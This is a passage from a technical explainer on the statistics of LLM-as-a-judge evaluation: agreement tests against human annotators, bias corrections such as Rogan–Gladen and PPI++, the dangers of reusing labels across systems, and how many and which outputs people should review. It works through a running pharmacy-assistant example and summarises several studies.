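Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within a dataset. For photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric.

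The test needs identifiable people who have each labelled many of the same outputs, which crowdsourced projects rarely have. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the outputs, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares agreement in this mixed panel with agreement in the all-human one, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.6, its disagreement is 0.4, so the mixed panel's disagreement may rise to 0.44, which is an alpha of 0.56. The judge passes if it stays within this margin in at least 95% of the resamples.

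Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first. They passed in 95 when each used the best of five prompting techniques, but that figure may be too high because each model had several tries. About 100 outputs were often enough for the test. So even in late 2026, a judge fails this test at least about half the time, and the outcome depends mainly on the task.

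Neither test limits how much the judge's errors can bias an average. Suppose each of the three pharmacists is wrong on 20% of answers, with errors that cancel out in the pass rate, and the judge is wrong on 15%, always by passing a bad answer. The judge would pass either test easily because it agrees with the other pharmacists more often than any one of them does, yet its pass rate would be 15 points too high. Passing the test may justify using the judge in place of one of several annotators, but an average of its scores still needs to be corrected for bias.

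A judge can also do well by giving the most common score. On SummEval, where most human scores are similar, Mistral v3's scores had the lowest correlation with human scores among the six models (0.12), but it had the highest average a_J, the measure that Calderon and colleagues recommend for comparing judges. They suspect that this is partly because the scores are imbalanced, and they offer a version of the test that adjusts for the imbalance.

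### The test in use: German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used the alternative annotator test to check a language-model judge for German law exams, which are hard to grade consistently. In an earlier study it cites, 23 graders marked the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

For *BenGER*, five reviewers blindly graded 45 case solutions, with three reviews of each. People had written 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and language models had written the other 15. Scores from the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human grade, and their average was almost identical to the reviewers'. The judge's typical error was 11 points out of 100, while the highest and lowest human grades for a solution were 24 points apart on average. By these measures,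 the judge's grades look like those of a typical reviewer.

On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each reached ω = 0.60 and passed, while four other judges failed. On solutions written by language models, the main judge's ω was zero, and the winning rate fell for all six judges. This matters because the benchmark is meant to rank language models.

Both results are weak evidence, though. With five reviewers, ω can move only in steps of 0.2, and the 95% interval around the main judge's 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. For the solutions by language models, each reviewer had only about nine cases on average, far below the recommended 50 to 100, so even a good judge might have failed. The judge's correlation with people also fell on those solutions, to 0.64, which suggests that at least part of the decline is real. Nagl and colleagues present the pass as a promising direction,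 not an established result.

(They also ran a version with a single expert as the reference and describe its allowance of 0.2 as stricter than 0.15. In the formula above, a larger allowance makes the test easier to pass.)

### Agreement depends on the people and the material

*BenGER*'s judge agreed less with people when the material changed. Using different human raters can affect agreement even more. Narayanan found that one judge's scores tracked those of SummEval's experts but not its crowdworkers, and argued in November 2026 that agreement depends on both the judge and the human panel.

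Evaluators often check that a panel's average ratings are reliable, meaning that a similar panel would give much the same averages, but that check would not have caught this problem. On coherence, for example, reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so both panels looked sound. As an easy extra check, Narayanan suggests calculating how much of the variation in the human ratings comes from differences between the systems. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the quality rated, and about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is no more than chance would produce. If a panel barely distinguishes the systems, agreement with it cannot show that a judge ranks them correctly.

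Judges also match people better on some qualities than on others. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 text conversations, using four sets of criteria for empathy. The median weighted kappa between experts and models, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.60. Agreement among the experts varied substantially, and the models were generally reliable where the experts were. A single overall figure would hide the criteria on which nobody agrees. The study also found some evidence that crowdworkers' ratings were closer than experts' to how much empathy the support seekers felt, so the panel that agrees best with the judge is not always the one whose opinion matters.

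### Reusing one system's labels for another

Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so a team might label one assistant's answers and use the result to correct the scores of every later assistant. Fiedler works out what happens if the judge's error rates differ between the two. Let B be the assistant with labels and A the new one. The correction then misses A's true pass rate by

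bias = (θ_A × ΔJ − ΔS) / J_B

where ΔJ is the judge's J on A minus its J on B, and ΔS is the same difference in specificity.

Suppose the pharmacy chain has labeled answers from its old assistant, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on them. The new assistant is right equally often, 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are more fluent, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.6. The raw pass rate rises from 66% to 70%. Correcting the new pass rate with the old error rates gives an estimate of (0.70 − 0.30)/0.6 = 67%, almost seven points too high. If the judge had started with a specificity of 0.3, and therefore a J of 0.2, the same four-point shift would have given an estimate of 80%.

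Switching to PPI++ does not help, because with reused labels it also needs a weight of 1/J, which magnifies the mismatch along with the real difference. PPI++ avoids the problem only when it uses labels from the system under evaluation.

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. When the judge's J was 0.3 on both models, the raw gap shrank to 1.5 points on average. Rogan–Gladen with reused labels grew steadily more biased as the difference in the judge's J between the two models (ΔJ) increased. By ΔJ = 0.3, its estimates were further from the true value than the raw scores were, and its intervals contained the true value less often. With PPI++ and each model's own labels, coverage stayed near 95% throughout.

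### A correction with the wrong sign

The failure was worse on real data. Fiedler had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A judge read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the MMLU-Pro answer key, so the size of every error is known. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set.

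The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Labels from | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | – | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | none | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, reused labels | Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, own labels | both models | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
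| PPI++, same number of labels as the reused set | both models | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | both models | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better by about five points. The raw scores put it 13 points behind, and the correction with reused labels put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The main cause was a difference in the judge's sensitivity, which was 99% on Qwen's correct answers but only 75% on Gemma 3's. The bias formula predicts that using Qwen's labels would underestimate Gemma 3's accuracy by about 46 points. The corrected estimate was 24%, against a true accuracy of 77%. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected difference also had the wrong sign, at −21.8 points.

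PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the gap by about ten points, and three of its four biology intervals (two for each judge) did not contain the true value. The overestimate was nearly the same with both judges. PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled sample when the judge is poor, so the error probably came from which third of the questions was labelled. Doubling the labels per question set narrowed the intervals but did not move them closer to the true value.

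### J, ΔJ and when reuse is defensible

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and ΔJ between them, with confidence intervals, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13, which was a clear warning against trusting the corrected comparison.

Reusing labels can mislead even when the interval for ΔJ includes zero. This happened in maths, where the correction with reused labels gave Qwen a confident lead although the models were practically tied. For the pharmacy chain, labels from 200 answers per assistant would also be too few to show that reuse is safe. With 120 good and 80 bad answers from each, the standard error of ΔJ is about 0.08, so the evaluator could easily miss a true difference of 0.16. If that difference came entirely from the judge's lower specificity on the new assistant,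 the corrected pass rate would be almost 11 points too high.

ΔJ can also be zero when the error rates have changed. Suppose the judge's sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 1.0 on the new assistant while its specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. J stays at 0.6, but the bias formula gives an error of 0.1/0.6, or 17 points. Something similar probably happened with the engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen (0.64 against 0.80), its sensitivity was slightly higher, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The correction with reused labels put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both.

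Reusing labels is defensible when J is fairly high on both systems, the labels show that sensitivity and specificity barely differ between them, and the gap being measured is much larger than any bias that the remaining uncertainty allows. A team might reasonably reuse labels to discard an assistant that appears 30 points worse than the current one, but should not reuse them to choose between two assistants a few points apart. Reuse also saves less work than it first appears to, because the team needs some labels from the new system to check the error rates. PPI++ can use those new labels directly.

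When diagnostics are bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the formula that gives the most appealing answer. In law, Mistral Large's J was below 0.2 for both models. Its raw scores still put the difference between the models at 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, but only because it overrated both by nearly the same amount.

### A task on which judges are weak

Automated research would depend on models that can tell good research ideas from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this with proposals for AI safety experiments, written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four experienced safety researchers independently scored each set of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

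Researchers working alone agreed on only an estimated 53% of preferences. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues measured this against the other pair of researchers, who had not been in the same conversation, so the increase does not simply reflect one partner giving way to the other. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

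On those pairs, the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of it. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so these results can't establish which model is best.

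The human figure is also less reliable than it looks. Baig and colleagues estimated it by drawing a score for each proposal from the other pair of researchers, so the two scores often came from different people, whereas the models saw both proposals together. On the 50 proposal pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might improve both the human and the model judgments.

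A judge this weak is nearly useless even after correction. If it picks the preferred proposal 60% of the time regardless of order, J is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, and the squared correlation with human preferences is 0.04. With PPI++ and unlimited judge verdicts, 100 human labels would give about as much precision as 104 without the judge. Dividing by J would multiply every mismatch by five. Evaluators should keep relying on people for such tasks.

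### When to recalibrate

When the judge or its prompt changes, the human labels remain valid, and the evaluator only has to rerun the judge on the stored outputs. Nagl and colleagues did much the same when they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini, rescoring every solution and repeating the comparison with the reviewers. A team that used the stored labels to improve the judge's prompt should test the new prompt on labels it held back, since the prompt may overfit the labels used to improve it.

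A new model needs its own blind labels, and so does a major update to an existing one. The biology example shows how much a judge's sensitivity can differ between two models that answer the same questions.

A new kind of prompt can matter just as much, even if the judge and the model stay the same. When Mistral Large judged Qwen's answers in Fiedler's tests, its J was 0.52 in maths, 0.45 in engineering, 0.38 in biology and 0.18 in law. If the pharmacy chain's assistant starts answering questions about children's doses, the labels from adult questions may not describe the judge's errors on the new ones. The pharmacist should label a random sample of the new questions before the chain includes such questions in its corrected average.

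## How many outputs people should review

Collecting new human labels for every system is expensive, so evaluators need to know how few they can collect. There is no standard share of outputs that people should review, and Kim found "very little guidance" on how much human review to keep when language models do most of the grading.

Many studies that use an LLM judge include no human review. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, extracted the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 246 had no human evaluation, and only 254 compared the judge's scores with human scores. The other 179 had both kinds of score but reported no comparison, although about three-quarters of them had people and the judge rate at least one of the same qualities. The practice is little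 better in medicine, where *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* found no human validators in 13 of 49 studies and a median of three in the rest.

### Review rates in practice

Among studies that check their judges, the number of outputs people review varies widely. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots treat users differently depending on their names. People checked 198 of one model's answers, a 5% sample drawn at random within each topic and user group. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly-detection assistants, also used a random 5%, which came to 370 questions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviewed 50 of 480 responses, about 10%. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal AI agents, used 48 samples. By contrast, Texas had people score 28% of its school test responses,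 partly because each score matters to a particular student.

A sample's usefulness depends on which outputs it includes and how people review them, as well as on its size. All 50 responses in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* came from one model under one condition, so nobody checked the judge on the other models or conditions. In *RobustMAD*, reviewers saw the judge's score and explanation and only agreed or disagreed, because blind scoring on five scales seemed too laborious. A larger sample does not reduce anchoring to the judge's score, so a smaller blind sample would probably have been a better test.

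Very small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. In *PAST-Bench*, the judge's score was within 0.25 of the average human score on 68.8% of the 48 samples, while two people were that close to each other on 97.9%. With so few samples, the judge's figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points either way. The sample is large enough to show that the judge is worse than a second person, but too small to measure the difference precisely.

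### Why the number matters more than the share

If people review a random n of N outputs, the standard error of the average human label is

standard error = √[σ² × (1/n − 1/N)]

where σ² is the variance of the human labels, or 0.24 when 60% of outputs are good. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, use a general form of this formula for samples drawn within groups. The total N enters only through 1/N, which is tiny unless people review a large part of the outputs. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

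| Outputs | 200 reviews | 5% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.4 | 10.7 (20 reviews) |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 2.1 (500 reviews) |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.2 (50,000 reviews) |

A sample of 200 reviews gives almost the same precision for ten thousand outputs as for a million. Reviewing a fixed 5% of outputs gives too few reviews for a small evaluation and far more than most large ones need.

The 1/N term applies only if the evaluator wants the average for those outputs alone. If the pharmacy chain wants to know how good its assistant is in general, including on next month's questions, the term drops out. Even reviewing all 400 answers would then leave a standard error of 2.4 points.

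Evaluators need enough human-reviewed outputs in each group they want to report on. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) had 200 human-checked responses, but most of its risk categories contained too few of them for a reliable estimate. If the pharmacist spread 200 reviews evenly over 20 classes of medicine, each class would get ten reviews, and its estimate would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

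Whether reviewers rate new outputs or give second opinions also matters. In the study by Abeliuk and colleagues, three people rated each of the 198 answers, for a total of 594 ratings. Repeated ratings are sensible for testing a judge, because averaging them removes some of the human noise from the comparison, but they are inefficient for estimating an average. If rater noise is as large as the real differences between outputs, which Chaganty and colleagues found to be roughly true of most rating tasks, an average based on one rating of each of 594 outputs would have half the variance of one based on three ratings of each of 198.

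### Kim's sample-size formula

Kim starts with n*, the number of human labels that would give the required precision without a judge. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way. That takes about 200 labels, so n* = 200. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

The next step is to predict each human score from the judge's score. Let ρ be the correlation between the predicted and actual human scores. The predictions then account for a share ρ² of the variance in human scores, and the remaining 1 − ρ² is what the judge misses. The evaluator has predictions for all N outputs but can measure the remainder only on the n that people review. The variance of the combined estimate is therefore

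σ² × [ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n]

This is the PPI++ variance in a different form. Setting it equal to σ²/n*, the variance of n* human labels alone, and solving for n gives

n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

With n* = 200, ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 judge scores, the numerator is 60 and the denominator is 0.93, so about 65 reviews are enough. With only 400 judge scores, the denominator falls to 0.65 and the number of reviews needed rises to about 92. Kim's example allows 100 reviews with 400 judge scores, slightly more than the formula requires. Adding judge scores never reduces the number of reviews needed below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

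The table shows how many reviews it takes to match 200 human labels. The pharmacy judge has a ρ² of 0.385.

| ρ² | 400 judge scores | 2,000 judge scores | Unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 163 | 160 |
| 0.385 | 152 | 128 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 22 | 20 |

Once there are a few thousand judge scores, using a better judge saves far more human work than collecting more scores from the same one. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². Its formulas closely matched simulations except with fewer than 20 human labels, so the bottom row of the table is near the limit of what the theory supports.

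A ρ² of 0.7 is optimistic for many tasks. Liu and colleagues tested two recent open judges on human preferences from three public datasets, with a quarter of the outputs labelled. A linear correction reduced the mean squared error by between 5.5% and 38%, depending on the judge and dataset, when the scores were not used to choose which outputs to label. Those reductions correspond to ρ² values of about 0.05 to 0.4. In Abeliuk and colleagues' study, the squared rank correlations between judges and people were 0.31 for how technical an answer was and 0.18 for how helpful it was.

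A judge's agreement rate with people can't be used in place of ρ². The judge that Xu and colleagues audited agreed with people on about 93% of answers, and its error rates imply a ρ² of about 0.75 at the benchmark's real mix of verdicts. In the earlier variation where it passed 90% of answers, agreement was still 91%, but ρ² would be only 0.45. Dorner and colleagues prove that no agreement rate below 100% guarantees any saving, because chance alone can produce high agreement when most outputs are good.

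### The cheapest mix of reviews and judge scores

Kim's formula treats the number of judge scores as given. If the evaluator can generate and score as many outputs as the budget allows, the question becomes how to divide the money. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work this out for a fixed budget. The judge scores every output at a cost of c_J, and each output has the same probability p of also going to a person, at a cost of c_H. The average cost per output is then c_J + p × c_H. With plain PPI, the variance contributed by each output is

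Var(H) − MSE + MSE/p

where Var(H) is the variance of the human scores and MSE is the judge's mean squared error against them. For pass/fail verdicts, the MSE is simply the judge's error rate. A fixed budget buys fewer outputs as the cost of each one rises, so the best p minimizes the product of cost and variance:

p = √[(c_J/c_H) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE)]

Suppose a human review costs $10 and a judge score costs 10 cents, a ratio of 0.01, and Var(H) is 0.24. If the judge is wrong on 18% of answers, the best review rate is √(0.01 × 0.18/(0.24 − 0.18)), or about 17%. If it is wrong on 5%, the best rate is about 5%. The table shows what a $2,000 budget would buy.

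| Judge error rate | Review rate | Outputs judged | Outputs reviewed | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 18% | 17% | 1,092 | 189 | 238 |
| 5% | 5% | 3,263 | 167 | 672 |

The review rate is more than three times as high with the weaker judge as with the better one, but the number of reviews is nearly the same. The better judge lowers the rate mainly because it makes scoring thousands more outputs worthwhile. Most of the money still goes to human reviewers.

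If the MSE is at least Var(H) × c_H/(c_H + c_J), the best review rate is 100%. In this example the limit is 0.238, so an evaluator whose judge is wrong on 24% of answers should drop it and spend the whole budget on human review. This rule is stricter than necessary because plain PPI uses the judge's scores unadjusted. If the evaluator first converts them into predicted human scores, the pharmacy judge's MSE falls from 0.18 to about 0.15 and the best review rate falls from 17% to 13%. After that conversion, almost any judge whose scores have some correlation with human scores is worth its 10 cents.

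The formula does not suit a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, because the evaluator cannot add more outputs. It also leaves out the cost of generating outputs, which can be much higher than the cost of judging when an agent works for hours on each task. An evaluator who runs extra tasks only for the evaluation should add that cost to c_J, which raises the best review rate.

### Why judges of frontier models save at most half the labels

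The possible saving depends on how large ρ² can be. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail verdicts, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. They also use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method can beat PPI++ with its best weight when all the outputs are random samples. Together, these results mean such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

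The proof that ρ² is at most 0.5 is mostly calculus. Once the agreement rate and the model's true score are fixed, choosing the judge's specificity also determines its sensitivity. Dorner and colleagues differentiate ρ² with respect to specificity and find that the only turning point in the allowed range is where ρ² is zero. The maximum must therefore be at one end of the range. If specificity is 0, ρ² is never more than 1/9. If specificity is 1, the judge catches every bad output and all its mistakes are good outputs that it fails. For agreement rates above two-thirds, ρ² is then highest when the agreement rate and the model's score are the same number r, which gives

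ρ² = (2r − 1)/(2r)

This approaches 0.5 as r approaches 1. (At lower agreement rates, ρ² is at most 1/4.)

For example, suppose the assistant answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90 of those answers. In the best case, the judge fails all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones, so half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with unlimited judge scores are as informative as 180 human labels alone.

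In experiments with leading models from 2024, the savings were usually even smaller. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers replaced the answer key, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts' preferences as the truth, it approached two for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

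Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdicts with its stated probabilities helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B graded the slightly weaker Llama 3 70B, the saving rose just above a factor of two, but it stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old now, but the theorem applies to any judge that is no more accurate than the system it grades, so it still applies to newer judges if the systems they grade improve just as fast.

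The limit does not apply when checking an answer is easier than producing one. The judge that Xu and colleagues audited had a reference answer to compare with, and it was right far more often than the agents, which scored about 41%. Its ρ² was about 0.75, so using it could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Under Dorner and colleagues' more general bound, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce that number at most fourfold, and one that makes a tenth as many can reduce it at most twentyfold.

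However, a judge that is more accurate than the model it grades does not necessarily save a large share of the labels. The pharmacy judge correctly grades 82% of answers from an assistant that is right on only 60%, but it saves less than 40% of the labels.

### Five thousand judge labels added to 200 human ones

*The RAT*, the study of document-retrieval systems, measured how little a weak judge adds. The researchers started with 200 human-labelled examples, added 500 or 5,000 labelled only by GPT-4o mini, and averaged the results over many random samples. The table shows the width of the 95% credible intervals for two quantities. "Correct behaviour" means that the system answered correctly when it had found the right documents and declined to answer when it had not.

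| Judge labels added | Correct answers | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| 500 | 0.118 | 0.084 |
| 5,000 | 0.115 | 0.080 |

The average error of the estimates barely changed. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so 5,000 judge labels were equivalent to about 35 human labels for the share of correct answers and about 75 for correct behaviour. Most of the benefit came from the first 500 judge labels.

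The judge's false passes explain the result. It passed 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones, so ρ² was only about 0.17. Kim's formula predicts that 5,000 judge labels should narrow the interval for correct answers by about 9%, and the actual reduction was 8%. An evaluator could have worked out beforehand that paying for thousands of judge labels would narrow the interval only slightly.

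### Rare failures need other numbers

A sample that measures a 60% pass rate well can miss a rare failure completely. If a share f of all outputs is dangerous, the chance that n random reviews contain none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after a clean sample, which is approximately

f = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the pharmacist reviews 300 random answers and finds no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 dangerous answers in a month with 10,000 answers. She would have to review 3,000 answers and find no dangerous advice to lower that limit to one in a thousand. The usual standard error can't provide this limit because it is zero when all the labels are the same.

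The rule also assumes that she recognizes every dangerous answer. If she catches only 80% of them, finding none in 300 reviews is compatible with a rate of 1.25%.

A judge does little to reduce these numbers when people review answers at random. Suppose 1% of answers are dangerous and a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. Among 10,000 answers, it would correctly fail 99 dangerous ones and wrongly fail 99 safe ones. Its ρ² would be 0.49, in line with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, so even this judge would reduce the number of labels needed by only about half. The pharmacy judge, which has a specificity of 0.7, would have a ρ² of 0.04 and reduce it by almost nothing. Reviewing more of the answers that the judge fails is a much better way to find rare failures.

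### Pilot studies and overconfident plans

All these formulas need a value for ρ² or the judge's error rate before the main review begins. Evaluators usually get it from a pilot study, in which people label a few outputs. Kim warns that if the pilot overestimates ρ², the plan will include too few reviews. Suppose the pharmacy chain plans 65 reviews and 2,000 judge scores because it estimated ρ² at 0.7 from a pilot. If the true value is 0.5, the result will be only as precise as one from 126 human labels alone, instead of the intended 200. If the true value is 0.385, that number falls to 104.

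Small pilots make such mistakes likely. If scores are roughly normally distributed and 30 pilot labels give a ρ² of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.85, so the number of reviews needed could be anywhere from 34 to 112. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derive a bound on the number of human labels needed to measure a judge's agreement with people to a chosen precision. Using this bound is one way to decide how big a pilot should be.

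Two common practices make the correlation estimated from the pilot too high on average. A team may try several judge prompts on the pilot and keep the one with the highest correlation, which is partly due to chance. Or it may run the pilot on unusually clear examples, where people and judges agree more than they will on later ones.

Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low ρ² or checking how the required number of reviews changes over a plausible range. In the example, planning for the low end of the interval would mean 112 reviews instead of 65. If ρ² then turned out to be 0.7, the extra 47 reviews would still improve the final estimate, making it about as precise as one from 330 human labels alone. Liu and colleagues count every pilot label toward the total budget. If the pilot was a random sample from the same outputs, its labels can usually be reused in the main review, except for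 any that the team used to choose the judge's prompt.

A pilot can also give an evaluator the wrong n*. The number of labels needed to detect a difference between two systems is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) gives the example of a pilot that estimates an effect of 0.04 when the true effect is 0.01. The study then needs 16 times as many observations as planned.

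When two assistants are each right about 60% of the time, detecting a four-point difference between them with 80% probability requires about 2,350 human labels per assistant, and detecting a one-point difference requires about 37,700. It is safer to base n* on the smallest difference that would change the decision than on the difference found in a pilot.

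## Which outputs people should review

The precision of a human review also depends on which outputs people see. A random sample is the simplest choice. Evaluators can also sort the outputs into groups and sample from each (stratified sampling), review more of the outputs whose judge scores seem uncertain (uncertainty-based sampling), or review only the outputs that the judge flags as bad. Reviewing only flagged outputs finds many failures but cannot measure overall quality, as the earlier pharmacy example showed.

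### Flagged outputs and the overall failure rate

Suppose the pharmacy chain's judge scores 1,000 answers and flags 100 of them. The pharmacist reviews all 100 and finds 60 failures. She has read none of the other 900, so the overall failure rate could be anything from 6% to 96%.

She then reviews a random 90 of those 900 and finds 9 failures. Pooling all her reviews gives 69 failures in 190, or 36%, which is far too high because she read every flagged answer but only a tenth of the rest. Each of the 90 answers represents ten, so the 900 contain an estimated 90 failures. The correct estimate of the overall failure rate is (60 + 90)/1,000, or 15%.

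This calculation is an example of inverse-probability weighting. Each output has an inclusion probability π, the chance, fixed in advance, that a person reviews it. The evaluator divides each human label by π:

estimate = (1/N) × sum of Y/π over the reviewed outputs

Here Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Flagged answers have π = 1 and count once, while the others have π = 0.1 and count ten times.

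Every output needs an inclusion probability above zero, because no weight can make up for outputs that nobody could have reviewed. If the pharmacist never read answers that the judge passed with high confidence, she would never find the ones it was wrong about. Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. With π = 0.001, a single failure counts as 1,000, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes one. The weights are also wrong if a reviewer swaps a long answer for an easier one.

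The table compares ways of choosing the answers, using the failure rates from the example.

| Design | Flagged answers reviewed | Other answers reviewed | Failures found | Standard error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only | 100 | 0 | 60 | no estimate |
| All flagged, some others | 100 | 90 | 69 | 2.7 points |
| Simple random | about 19 | about 171 | about 29 | 2.3 points |
| Stratified, equal rates | 19 | 171 | about 29 | 2.1 points |
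| Stratified, best rates | 29 | 161 | about 34 | 2.1 points |

If people can review 190 answers, reviewing all 100 flagged answers and 90 of the 900 unflagged ones finds more than twice as many failures as a simple random sample of 190. But it measures the overall failure rate less precisely, because most of the failures are among the unflagged answers and only 90 of those are reviewed.

Kim combines inverse-probability weights with the judge's scores. An output that nobody reviews contributes its predicted human label Ŷ, and a reviewed one contributes Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ)/π, where Y is the human label and π is the probability of review. Suppose the human label is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the prediction for a bad answer is 0.9, and π is 0.1. Nine times out of ten, nobody reviews the bad answer and it contributes 0.9. Otherwise it contributes 0.9 + (0 − 0.9)/0.1 = −8.1. The average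 is 0, the correct label. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the review probabilities are right. The evaluator sets those probabilities, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but not biased.

### Sampling within score groups

One natural way to group outputs is by the judge's score. In the simplest version, the evaluator forms perhaps ten groups and has people label the same share of each. The estimate is a weighted average of the groups' average human labels, with each group weighted by its share of all outputs. The scores affect only which outputs people see, so the judge's bias cannot enter the estimate.

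Liu and colleagues found that this simple method is hard to improve on. In eight tests on human preferences, with a quarter of the outputs labelled, grouping by score reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38%. For most of the 19 systems in AttributedQA, a dataset of answers with cited evidence, the reduction was between a third and two-thirds. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the scores among outputs, so it came from the information in the scores.

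Also correcting the estimate with the judge's scores helped little. Even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. Outputs in the same group have similar scores, so the correction has little variation to use. It helped more when there were fewer groups.

Dividing outputs into more groups can increase the error. With a budget of 100 labels, splitting each of four task types into ten score groups made 40 groups, 30 of which received only two labels each. Using five score groups per task type gave a lower error.

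### Stratified PPI

Stratified PPI applies PPI++ separately within each group and then combines the results. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, developed the method at Google DeepMind. If group k contains a share w_k of all outputs, then

estimate = sum of w_k × [Ȳ_k + λ_k(p̂_rest,k − p̂_cal,k)]

The terms in brackets are the PPI++ estimate for one group. Each group has its own weight λ_k on the judge's scores, so the scores can count much more on factual questions, where the judge is accurate, than on open-ended ones.

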